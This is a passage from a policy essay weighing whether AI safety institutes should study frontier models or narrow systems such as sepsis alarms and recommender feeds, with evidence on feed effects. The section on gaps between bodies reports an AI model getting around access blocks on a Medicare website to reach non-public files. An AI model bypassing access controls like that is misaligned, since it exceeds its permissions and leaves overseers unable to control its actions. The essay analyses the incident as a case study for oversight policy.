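The third row matters because no single test result would have been right for every hospital. Outside tests of the model's first version gave results from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explained that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

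The case also has limits as evidence for the deployed-systems view. Both Michigan studies compared scores the program had already produced with patients' records, without running an experiment on the wards, so they are closer to good model tests than the slogan about model properties would suggest. The researchers also counted missed alerts, not deaths. A doctor can recognise sepsis without an alert, so the results show that the tool was ineffective but not how many patients it harmed.

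Epic's next step gives some support to fixing faults at the source. In 2022 the company released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four American health systems. It scored between 82% and 92%, beat the first version at every site, and stayed at 80% or more when they counted only predictions from before clinicians suspected sepsis. But in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version. And with the new version's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues advised every hospital to run its own tests.

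### A moving target

A model may be cheap and built into thousands of businesses' products by the time newer models push it out of the frontier category. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that the term "frontier model" is contested and that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model qualifies. Amba Kak heads the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she warned ministers and company executives at Bletchley that "we cannot give the present a clean chit", and asked what would happen to systems that were already public and affecting jobs and privacy.

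In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom made a related point when he vetoed the California bill with the training-compute threshold. In his veto message, which the California committee reprinted, he said that smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as those the bill covered. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting.

A legislature can set a fixed threshold, so that a model above it stays covered however old it becomes. The California bill would have done this, but it would still have missed small models like o1-mini. An institute can also reply that it tested today's cheap models when they were new and still has the results, though these may not apply to a version that a business has since altered.

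The objection is mostly about old chatbots. The sepsis program was never a frontier model, so it didn't lose any scrutiny when newer models came out.

### Whose interests the frontier serves

The signatories of the open letter pointed out that the corporations building frontier systems were also trying to shape the rules for them. A focus on future models can suit these companies because it draws attention away from what they already sell and presents their products as extraordinarily powerful. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science* by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, observed that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems.

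Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, was more concerned with who gets the attention of governments. Marsh's *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* compared the €113 million that technology companies had spent lobbying the European Union in a year with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the field's main charitable funds spends on advocacy. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it compares a whole industry with a single fund. But Marsh's broader point is reasonable, that frontier risk already had wealthy backers, unlike people whom an algorithm had refused a welfare payment.

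Company influence can also affect the tests. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current methods serve companies better than the public or regulators. The institute found that companies give priority to measuring performance and to faults that might embarrass them.

A claim can be true even if a company benefits from it. Marsh accepted that governments should pay attention to national-security risks, even speculative ones. An institute that moved to recommender systems would still have to deal with these companies, since Google and Meta run some of the largest feeds and also build general-purpose models. The objection is a strong reason for an institute to have its own money and design its own tests, but a weaker basis for deciding what it should study.

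### How small harms could add up

These arguments leave one frontier-first premise unanswered, that the worst outcome from a frontier model is far worse than anything narrow AI could cause. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenged it directly in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. On the decisive route, a single superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

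The accumulative route has four stages. An AI system causes a local disturbance, such as a wave of false news or an error in automated trading. The effects spread through connected parts of society. They then reinforce one another, as when financial losses feed political unrest. Eventually society passes a threshold beyond which it can't correct itself.

Fabricated news could matter even to someone who cares only about catastrophes. Suppose a continent-wide blackout has a one in a thousand chance of ending in collapse while people trust official instructions, but a one in a hundred chance after years of fabricated news have eroded that trust. The fabricated news would have made collapse ten times as likely, even though no single false story was a disaster.

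Kasirzadeh answered two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replied that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh thought this complexity was realistic and a reason to monitor for early warning signs, but conceded that the monitoring systems and simulations still need a lot of work.

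Evidence is the weak point of this case. Kasirzadeh supported the accumulative route with a thought experiment set in 2040 and did not estimate its probability, so it is at least as speculative as the forecasts that the open letter criticised. Narrow AI is also not the main cause of harm in the story. Much of the manipulation comes from AI assistants and agents, and the final shock is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Anyone convinced by the story would have good reason to work on frontier models too. Kasirzadeh therefore asked for "equal attention" to the two routes, with central oversight of advanced AI and a network of bodies watching particular sectors.

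### What the critics ask for

None of these critics plainly asks a safety institute to put narrow AI first. The signatories of the open letter come closest, arguing that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. Marsh leans the same way. The Ada Lovelace Institute, Kak, Kasirzadeh, and Lazar and Nelson want a broader approach or equal treatment. Lazar and Nelson, for example, wanted researchers to study AI together with the people and institutions around it. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't rank the two kinds of system, and the California committee left the weighing to legislators. Hardly any of these critics discuss drug-discovery AI, and they mention social media feeds mostly in passing.

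The Ada Lovelace Institute made the most specific proposal. It wanted the British institute to work with sector regulators on testing AI products in particular settings, and to cover risks from systems that are "not necessarily 'frontier'". Its suggested test subjects included Red Box, a tool based on advanced AI that the government was trying out on its own officials. It also wanted the British institute and regulators to have legal powers to demand models and training data, and to block unsafe releases.

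Some opponents think a wider remit would lump unlike things together. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quoted Mike Solana, of the venture capital firm Founders Fund, who called the confusion of terms "totally absurd". But he was comparing human extinction with the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures, and a faulty hospital alarm is much easier to recognise as a safety problem.

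Cost is a more serious difficulty. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, well above the British institute's regular budget and many times the Australian institute's. Some of the work is inexpensive, though. The Michigan researchers found the faults in the sepsis program mainly by using hospital records, a clinical definition of sepsis and the scores the program had already produced.

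## The case for covering both

Hardly any critics would put narrow AI first, so the main alternative to a frontier focus is to cover both. A government can do this in two ways. It can divide the work, so that a technical institute studies frontier models while regulators who already know medicine, aviation or online safety deal with AI in their own fields. Or it can make one body responsible for every system that could cause serious harm, whether a chatbot, a recommender system or a protein model.

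Greg Sadler, who heads the Australian policy charity Good Ancestors, argued for dividing the work in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy about one of the charity's reports. Sadler said nobody disputes that the medicines regulator should manage AI in medical devices or that the aviation regulator should manage AI in aviation, but that no regulator was dealing with the risks of general-purpose AI. Sadler also wanted each risk to be assigned to whoever can best manage it.

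One argument for a single body is that when a hospital program overlooks a patient, the harm is the same however simple the program is. A single body could also move staff as risks change, without waiting for ministers to redraw the boundaries between agencies. Some of its staff's skills would apply to both kinds of system. For example, an evaluator who can spot that a sepsis alarm is copying doctors' suspicions can look for the same kind of fault in chatbots. In 2023, DSIT left room for the British institute to cover both by allowing it to study narrow systems with high potential for harm.

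The two forms of this argument set different standards for an institute. An institute that employs only chatbot testers is failing if it is supposed to cover everything, but it may be doing its job well if the government has divided the work among several bodies.

### Upstream and downstream in Australia

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, Australia divided the work into the upstream risks of a model and the downstream harms of its use, and gave its institute a role in both.

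This split applies to narrow AI as well as frontier AI. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which was an upstream fault in a very simple program, and the useless alerts were the downstream result. On paper, then, the Australian institute could examine a hospital's scoring program as readily as a chatbot.

However, the government gave the institute different work on each side. Under *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the institute produces technical findings on new capabilities and upstream risks. On downstream harms it mainly gathers and shares information, because the department thinks each sector's regulators are best placed to judge how people use AI there. Those regulators tell the institute about gaps they find in the law. The online safety regulator would therefore deal first with a feed that harmed teenagers,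 and the institute would advise. For biological risk, the Department of Home Affairs coordinates a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI.

Ministers followed the same pattern in July 2026, when they published a joint list of AI safety priorities. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the communications minister leads on a "digital duty of care", which would make AI companies responsible for preventing harms, and the attorney-general leads on privacy.

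### Charlton's two horizons

In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech to researchers and officials in Sydney that same month, Charlton described the government's approach as work on two horizons. The first, the near term, includes whether apps and chatbots are safe for children, whether an AI medical device works, whether employers use AI to watch their workers, and whether an automated decision about a welfare payment is fair. The second covers what he called structurally novel risks, such as systems that act with little oversight, the spread of dangerous biological knowledge, and above all misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

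Charlton thought near-term and frontier safety needed different institutions. Near-term safety is familiar work for consumer and product regulators. On the frontier, officials have to respond to risks before they can fully prove them, because by the time the evidence is undeniable it may be too late. Charlton said good policy keeps both in view "without letting either one crowd out the other".

Social media feeds appear on neither list. The closest entry on the first-horizon list is apps designed for children, and the closest on the second-horizon list is chatbots that influence what millions of people believe. Drug-discovery AI is also missing, unless it counts as a way of spreading biological knowledge.

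Charlton went on to say that the day's focus was the frontier, and the institute's first two projects fit that description:

- **Agents that deal with one another.** With the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, the institute is studying what happens when thousands of AI agents from different businesses negotiate, order and schedule among themselves. One agent's error or malicious instruction could spread through the network although no single company had done anything wrong.
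- **Alignment.** CSIRO, the national science agency, leads a project on how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems. The institute and its British partners support it.

Neither project concerns a feed, a hospital alarm or a welfare algorithm. According to the *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute, its joint tests with other countries have also dealt with general-purpose models. They examined, for example, how well the models work in different languages and whether agents leak data.

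Its recruitment also favoured frontier models. The government told applicants they would "assess risks from frontier models", in an advertisement quoted in *Join the Founding Team*, a Good Ancestors post (Freeman, Grundy and colleagues, 2025). According to the post's summary of the vacancies, the head of research and the research scientists needed experience of evaluating frontier systems, and none of the jobs required experience with recommender systems. An institute can change its projects in a few months, but it will keep the people it hired for much longer.

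But Kate Conroy, who heads the institute, told the same forum that the institute would address immediate harms as well as frontier risks, with attention to the most marginalised people, according to Weatherall. The project on agents is also closer to everyday use than it sounds, since the agents in Charlton's example handle contracts and deliveries. The institute's early work is therefore better described as focused on general-purpose models than on catastrophe. That is consistent with the plan, provided that regulators are in fact covering narrow AI.

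### What Australian specialists preferred

In late 2025, Good Ancestors asked 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy what the new institute's main mission should be. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported these answers:

| Preferred mission | Share |
|---|---|
| Both catastrophic frontier risks and broader harms | 58.2% |
| Catastrophic risks | 30.6% |
| Broader harms, such as bias and loss of privacy | 11.2% |

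Cyber Daily did not report how Good Ancestors found its respondents, so the figures can't be taken to represent Australian experts. (The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 139, so some respondents probably skipped the question.) The charity had publicly supported obligations on frontier developers. If it recruited through its own contacts, the sample probably leaned towards people who worry about catastrophic risks, which would make the majority in favour of covering both more striking.

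However, the question as reported did not require respondents to divide a fixed budget, which made "both" an easy answer. More than half of them said that funding below $10 million a year would stop them from taking a job at the institute, and its actual budget is below that. Among those who chose one side, catastrophic risks beat broader harms by nearly three to one, but we don't know what the 58% who answered "both" would choose if they had to pick. The survey also covered kinds of risk, not kinds of system. A respondent who worries about AI-designed pathogens might want the institute to test a narrow biological model first.

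### Europe and India

The European Union has gone furthest in building technical capacity for both kinds of system. Its executive, the European Commission, oversees each kind under a separate law. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and puts extra duties on the most capable, which the law presumes to include any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including risks from their recommender systems.

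Regulators need specialists in platform algorithms, and the European Commission set up the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency to provide them. The centre opened in Seville in 2023 as part of the Commission's in-house science service. Its staff study how platforms rank and recommend content. They also help the Commission's enforcement teams check what companies report about their own systems, though the centre can't issue fines itself.

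This arrangement avoids much of the competition for staff that a single small institute would face, because evaluators of chatbots and auditors of feeds work in different offices. It is also expensive and depends on two large pieces of legislation that Australia doesn't have. It leaves gaps too, because the AI Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, so a drug-discovery model that never leaves the laboratory can fall outside both laws.

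India took a cheaper route. In January 2025 its information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI safety institute on a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a central hub sets the direction and universities and other partners do the research. The government programme behind it had already chosen projects on bias in health care, tools for auditing algorithms and "machine unlearning" (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). A network like this can cover many kinds of AI because each partner has its own specialists. But a university team studying bias in hospitals can't easily switch to testing a new frontier model the week before its release, and may not have access to the model.

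### When a language model runs the feed

Another argument for covering both is that companies are now building narrow products out of general-purpose models. If so, a remit that separates the two will get harder to apply every year.

Feeds share technology with chatbots to varying degrees. In January 2026 X published code for its main feed. Its engineers had borrowed the ranking model's internal design from Grok, the chatbot from X's sister company xAI, but the model learns from records of what users did and has little else in common with a chatbot.

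Google went further on YouTube. In 2025 its researchers described a method called PLUM, which turns a Gemini language model into a video recommender:

1. The researchers give every video a short code, so that similar videos have similar codes.
2. They take a Gemini model that has already learned from ordinary text and continue its training on viewing histories and descriptions of videos, with the codes mixed in.
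3. They train it to produce the codes of videos that a particular user is likely to watch next.

They tested the result on live YouTube traffic as a source of candidate videos, the first step in the ranking process most feeds use.

In drug discovery, researchers often use an unmodified general-purpose model to direct a process. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, reported in 2025 on Robin, a system of agents that run on commercial language models. Robin read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed laboratory tests and drugs to try. People did the laboratory work. Robin then analysed their data, suggested a follow-up experiment and picked out ripasudil, a drug doctors already used for glaucoma. Google's AI co-scientist, which runs on Gemini, also proposed existing drugs for a type of leukaemia, and some of them inhibited cancer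 cells in the laboratory.

YouTube's recommender shows the problem with defining an institute's remit by model type. Suppose the remit covers only frontier models, as the British government defined them in 2023. The original Gemini qualifies as long as it keeps up with its rivals, but the version retrained for recommendations falls outside because it performs only one task. If another company skipped the retraining and used an ordinary frontier chatbot to rank posts based on a user's history, the remit would cover that chatbot, even though it was being used for the same purpose.

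| System | General-purpose? | Inside the remit? |
|---|---|---|
| A new Gemini model, as released | Yes | Yes |
| The same model, retrained to choose videos | Probably not | No |
| An unaltered frontier chatbot that orders a feed | Yes | Yes |
| A conventional ranking model | No | No |

The last three systems could show the same teenager the same posts in the same order. An institute with this remit could examine the model behind one of those feeds but would have to ignore the other two. A company could even take its system out of the remit by retraining it, which might leave users no better off.

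The "Probably not" in the table would be hard to confirm. A retrained model may keep some of its ability to write and answer questions, and the institute could find out how much only by testing it. It would therefore have to test the system before it knew whether it was allowed to.

The drug-discovery systems raise a different problem. Robin's language models are inside a frontier remit and a specialised molecule generator is outside it, but a laboratory can connect the two so that the language model decides what the generator looks for. Testing the language model alone may show that it can't design a molecule, and testing the generator alone may show that only an expert can operate it. Both findings could be true, and a beginner might still be able to design a molecule with the combined system. This is the best reason for evaluators of the two kinds of system to work in the same building,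 or at least on the same tests.

Frontier and narrow AI are still distinct. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, separated frontier AI from conventional tools because frontier AI can serve many purposes. A recommender that outputs only video codes can't help anyone attack a power station. Most of the narrow systems in earlier examples, such as the first sepsis alarm, contained no language model.

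People who would put frontier models first can also argue that, if general-purpose models are taking over narrow tasks, an institute that understands those models will understand a growing share of all AI. This argument works reasonably well for Robin but badly for feeds, because the harm there depends largely on what the company trains the recommender to maximise, and nobody can learn that from the original Gemini.

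A government can avoid the problem in the table by defining remits by use or reach, as the Digital Services Act does. The Act gives YouTube its duties because of the size of its audience, whether or not its recommender began as a language model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the AI Office responsible for AI systems inside the largest platforms, which would bring the two halves of the European arrangement closer together.

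### Choosing within a remit of everything

A body that may study any AI system still has to choose which ones to study. Suppose, for illustration, that an institute has 20 evaluators and that a serious study of one system occupies five of them for a year. It can study four systems a year. A remit to cover every seriously harmful AI doesn't settle whether those should be four chatbots, four feeds, or one of each and two biological models. Charlton's hope that neither horizon will crowd out the other has the same weakness, because it comes with no rule for preventing that.

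The director could rank systems by expected harm, but that requires estimates of likelihood, which people disagree about. Under a more practical rule, the director would also check whether anyone else is already examining the system. But if the single body leaves medical devices to the medicines regulator and recommender feeds to the online safety regulator wherever those regulators are doing the job, it becomes close to the divided arrangement. The two forms of the shared remit then differ mainly in who takes over when a regulator isn't doing the work.

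Australia's government spent two and a half years consulting on mandatory rules for high-risk AI throughout the economy, then dropped them. Good Ancestors supported the broad direction of the proposal, but argued in its submission, *Mandatory Guardrails*, that a single set of rules for all models, systems, developers and deployers would probably regulate too much, too little or both. This is a good objection to uniform law, but a weaker one to a research body with a broad remit, because the body can use different methods for feeds and chatbots.

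### Gaps between bodies

When a government divides the work among agencies, some problems will not clearly belong to any of them. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a Medicare statistics website and reached non-public files. No personal details were involved, and the government has since published the data. But Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, pointed out in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) that news of the breach took roughly three months to reach the government, and then went to a generic inbox.

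The incident spans both sides of the plan's split. A model's tendency to work around obstacles is an upstream risk. Arora also blamed how somebody had set up the agent, with a vague goal and no instruction to stop when denied access, which is a matter of use. Arora wanted every agent in use to have written limits stating what it may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. Neither a test of the model nor a rule about prompt reporting would supply those limits.

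On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident and proposed a new regulator for frontier companies, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The duties it would enforce, listed in EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), include permitting independent evaluations and reporting incidents quickly, so a specific body should learn of the next breach. The regulator would work with the institute. The government has not set a date for the legislation.

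The proposal would move Australia towards dividing oversight by type of company, since the duties would apply only to developers of the most technologically advanced models. If a social media firm downloaded a free language model and retrained it to rank posts, the new regulator would have no power over the firm, because it isn't a frontier developer. The online safety regulator would be responsible for the feed but might have no staff who can analyse how a language model works internally. The institute has such staff, but they are busy with agents and alignment. The feed could therefore go unexamined even though each body was acting within its remit.

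Fraser, a lawyer at Queensland University of Technology, had seen this weakness in the July priorities, before the government proposed the regulator. Fraser argued that most of the priorities were old policies from separate departments, and that it wasn't clear who would coordinate them. The prime minister was setting up an Office of AI, but its role and powers were uncertain. Fraser wanted the institute to have more money, greater independence, a clearer remit and stronger powers to hold companies to account. At present the institute can tell ministers that neither of two regulators is covering a system, but it can't order either of them to do so.

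## How much harm recommender systems do

A lack of public oversight of feeds is a serious gap only if feeds do serious harm. Researchers can test this by changing how a feed ranks posts for randomly chosen volunteers and comparing them with the rest. Most experiments of this kind have measured political attitudes, and the effects have been small or too small to detect. Research on teenagers' mental health points to greater harm, but very little of it separates the effect of the ranking algorithm from that of the rest of social media.

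### Thermometers and standard deviations

Political scientists measure feelings towards a group by asking people to rate it on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). One common measure of affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other political side, is the gap between people's ratings of their own party and its rival. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the rival 20 has a gap of 60 degrees.

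A standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. If test scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10 and follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations on that test is one point. Researchers use the unit to compare results from questionnaires with different scales. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 55% of it, and an effect of 0.03 would move them to above about 51%.

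### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on several experiments. In the best known, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some users from the ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The study lasted three months and included more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram.

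The change led people to spend much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less abuse. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, views on political issues or political knowledge.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory that feeds polarise people by surrounding them with those who agree. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

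These experiments were large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of roughly 0.03 standard deviations, so they are good evidence against a large short-term effect. They are weaker evidence about ordinary times. Facebook had already reduced the amount of partisan content before the study, and other researchers later found that Meta had changed its standard feed around the election in a way that favoured trustworthy news. The comparison group may therefore have had an unusually mild algorithm.

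### Switching it on

The 2020 experiments also tested only the removal of a ranked feed, from users who had had one for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and removing one on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and about three quarters of the participants were using the ranked feed, the default. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and got final answers from 4,965 people.

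Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The index combined policy priorities with views on the war in Ukraine and on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. About 25% of people who switched to the algorithm called those investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

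Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected affective polarisation, party loyalty or well-being.

The researchers traced the difference to the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed posts from traditional news outlets 58% less often, posts from political activists 27% more often, and conservative posts about a fifth more often. If the algorithm shows a user a conservative activist's post and she follows him, she will keep seeing his posts after she switches to the chronological feed. The data fit this explanation. After the experiment, people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts on their chronological feeds than people who had not.

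Guess and colleagues showed that removing the algorithm from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months did not change their politics. The experiment could not rule out that the algorithm had changed their politics earlier, because its influence might have persisted through the accounts they already followed.

But the X result does not show that Facebook's algorithm had a hidden effect of this kind. Only about 1,200 of the participants began on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may have differed from other users in ways the survey didn't measure. The asymmetry also doesn't support the claim that ranking causes partisan hatred, since affective polarisation did not change in either direction.

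It is also debatable whether a conservative shift counts as harm, since a conservative might welcome it. The stronger objection is that a company changed its users' opinions without telling them, which would apply equally to a shift to the left. The company may not have intended the change. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thought the algorithm was promoting whatever drew engagement, which in that country and year happened to be conservative content. In another country the same design might favour the left.

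### Changing what the algorithm promotes

A chronological feed is a blunt comparison, because it changes thousands of things about what a person sees. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed one thing. Their study, which *Science* published in 2025, used a browser extension that intercepted each participant's X feed and rearranged it within seconds:

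1. A language model picked out the political posts.
2. It scored each one for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or contempt for the other party.
3. If a post showed at least four of the eight, the extension moved it far down the feed for one group. For another group, it added more such posts.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with changes to the feed in the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Both confidence intervals came close to zero, so the true effects could be anywhere from very small to about twice these estimates. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the milder feed, but that difference had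 disappeared by the final survey.

Removing about nine tenths of the hostile posts for a week produced a change of only two degrees. But Piccardi and colleagues calculated that this change is as large as roughly three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation.

A much larger trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tested whether such an effect lasts. Stray, Baker and colleagues invited researchers to submit better ranking algorithms. They chose three entries, added two of their own, and tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 users for six months around the 2024 election. One algorithm ranked thoughtful posts higher and insulting ones lower. Another inserted stories from reliable news organisations across the political spectrum.

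Together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between the parties' feeling-thermometer ratings by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for opponents, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the algorithms that replaced familiar posts with news or posts that challenged their stereotypes.

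The results from 2020 and 2026 are more consistent than their headlines suggest. A fall of 0.027 standard deviations is about the smallest change the Facebook experiments could have detected, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size in 2020.

These trials show that hostile posts make people somewhat more hostile, and that a company could reduce the effect. They don't show whether today's algorithms make matters worse than a chronological feed would. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found some evidence that the algorithms do. Twitter users thought worse of their political opponents after reading posts chosen for engagement than after reading posts from a chronological feed. But Milli and colleagues asked for reactions to single posts, and Gauthier and colleagues found no lasting difference in hostility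 after seven weeks of one feed or the other.

### Teenagers and depression

Experts disagree sharply about how social media affects teenagers. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three American reports issued within about 18 months of one another. The Surgeon General's office wanted to limit children's access to social media. The National Academies of Sciences concluded that research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level. The American Psychological Association called social media neither inherently good nor bad for young people. Fewer than 1% of the reports' sources overlapped.

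Surveys consistently find that heavy users are less happy. A review of 153 studies of children's digital media use, reported by HealthDay (2026), linked social media to depression, self-harming thoughts and other problems, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.21. A correlation of 0.21 means that social media use accounts for about 4% of the variation in the outcome, and one of 0.09 means less than 1%. Averages like these can hide a higher risk among the heaviest users. In a British survey of 10,904 children aged 14, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour.

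None of this shows which came first. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones, and a bad home or school could cause both the unhappiness and the phone use. Dolan (2026), *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents in which compulsive use and depression seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls. The study found no such cycle for anxiety. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, argued that time on social media predicts almost nothing once researchers account for personality, family and school, and dismissed recent American jury decisions on the subject as poor science.

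Experiments can help show whether social media use or poor mental health came first. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026), a review of 35 experiments with 7,160 people, found that those who cut back or stopped reported less depression (by 0.22 standard deviations) and less anxiety (by 0.19). *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials and found a similar figure for depression, 0.25. Ferguson's earlier analysis of 27 studies found an average benefit of 0.09, which was not clearly different from zero.

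Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch, who make the fullest case that social media harms adolescents, think Ferguson's figure is low because it combines different kinds of experiment. *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026) cites a reanalysis of the same data, in which breaks shorter than a week made people feel worse, perhaps because they missed their apps, while longer breaks made them feel better by 0.16 standard deviations. This explanation is reasonable, but dividing the data after seeing the results makes it easier to find a favourable pattern.

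The newest experiments are less encouraging. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four studies by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada, with more than 870 young adults. The researchers told people to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day and checked usage data from their phones. Mental health did not improve, but most people exceeded their limits. In the first three studies, participants started at nearly three hours a day, and those given a limit cut back by only about 12 to 29 minutes. The results are strong evidence that telling people to cut back doesn't improve mental health, but much weaker evidence about whether actually cutting back would.

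In all of these experiments, participants know whether they have given up social media, and many expect to feel better, so their answers may partly reflect that expectation. Most participants have also been of college age, and we can learn only a limited amount about a 13-year-old who uses Instagram throughout puberty by studying a 20-year-old who gives it up for three weeks.

I think the evidence favours a modest effect on depression in young adults, and a larger effect is quite possible among the heaviest users. The case for an effect on younger teenagers is plausible but less direct. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) notes that there is no clear evidence that social media apps harm most adolescents. This is compatible with serious harm to a minority.

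### How much of this is the algorithm

Quitting Instagram ends a person's exposure to its ranking algorithm, but it also ends the messages from friends, the bullying, the pictures of other people's holidays and the habit of scrolling in bed. For a safety institute deciding whether to study recommender systems, the effect of the whole platform is an upper bound, perhaps a very loose one, on the harm it could find in ranking.

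Some evidence suggests that much of the harm has other causes. Haidt and Rausch cited a study which found that symptoms of mental illness rose among American college students soon after they got access to Facebook, between 2004 and 2006. Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so a feed algorithm did not cause most of the rise. The two experiments that changed only the feed and also measured well-being, by Gauthier and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues, found no measurable change in well-being. Both recruited adults, so neither can rule out an effect on teenagers.

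Ranking could still do harm indirectly, by keeping people on the app. Guess and colleagues found that people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds weren't ranked by the algorithm. If five hours a day is worse for a teenager than two, and a good algorithm accounts for the other three, then the algorithm contributes to the harm even if every post it picks is harmless. Haidt and Rausch quoted a TikTok executive who said that children watch because the algorithm is "really good", and who worried that watching displaced other things, such as sleep.

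These platforms also use recommender systems outside their feeds. Snapchat, for example, suggests people to add as friends. According to an internal presentation that Haidt and Rausch quote from court filings, drug dealers used Snapchat's sharing features to reach teenagers they would never have met otherwise. In 2022 the company was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual images. A separate internal survey found that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. These harms are severe and evident without subtle statistical tests, but the published figures don't show how many cases began with a recommendation and how many with a search or a message from a stranger.

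### Myanmar

The gravest accusation against a recommender system is that Facebook's contributed to mass killing in Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of murder, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. Facebook acknowledged that year that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

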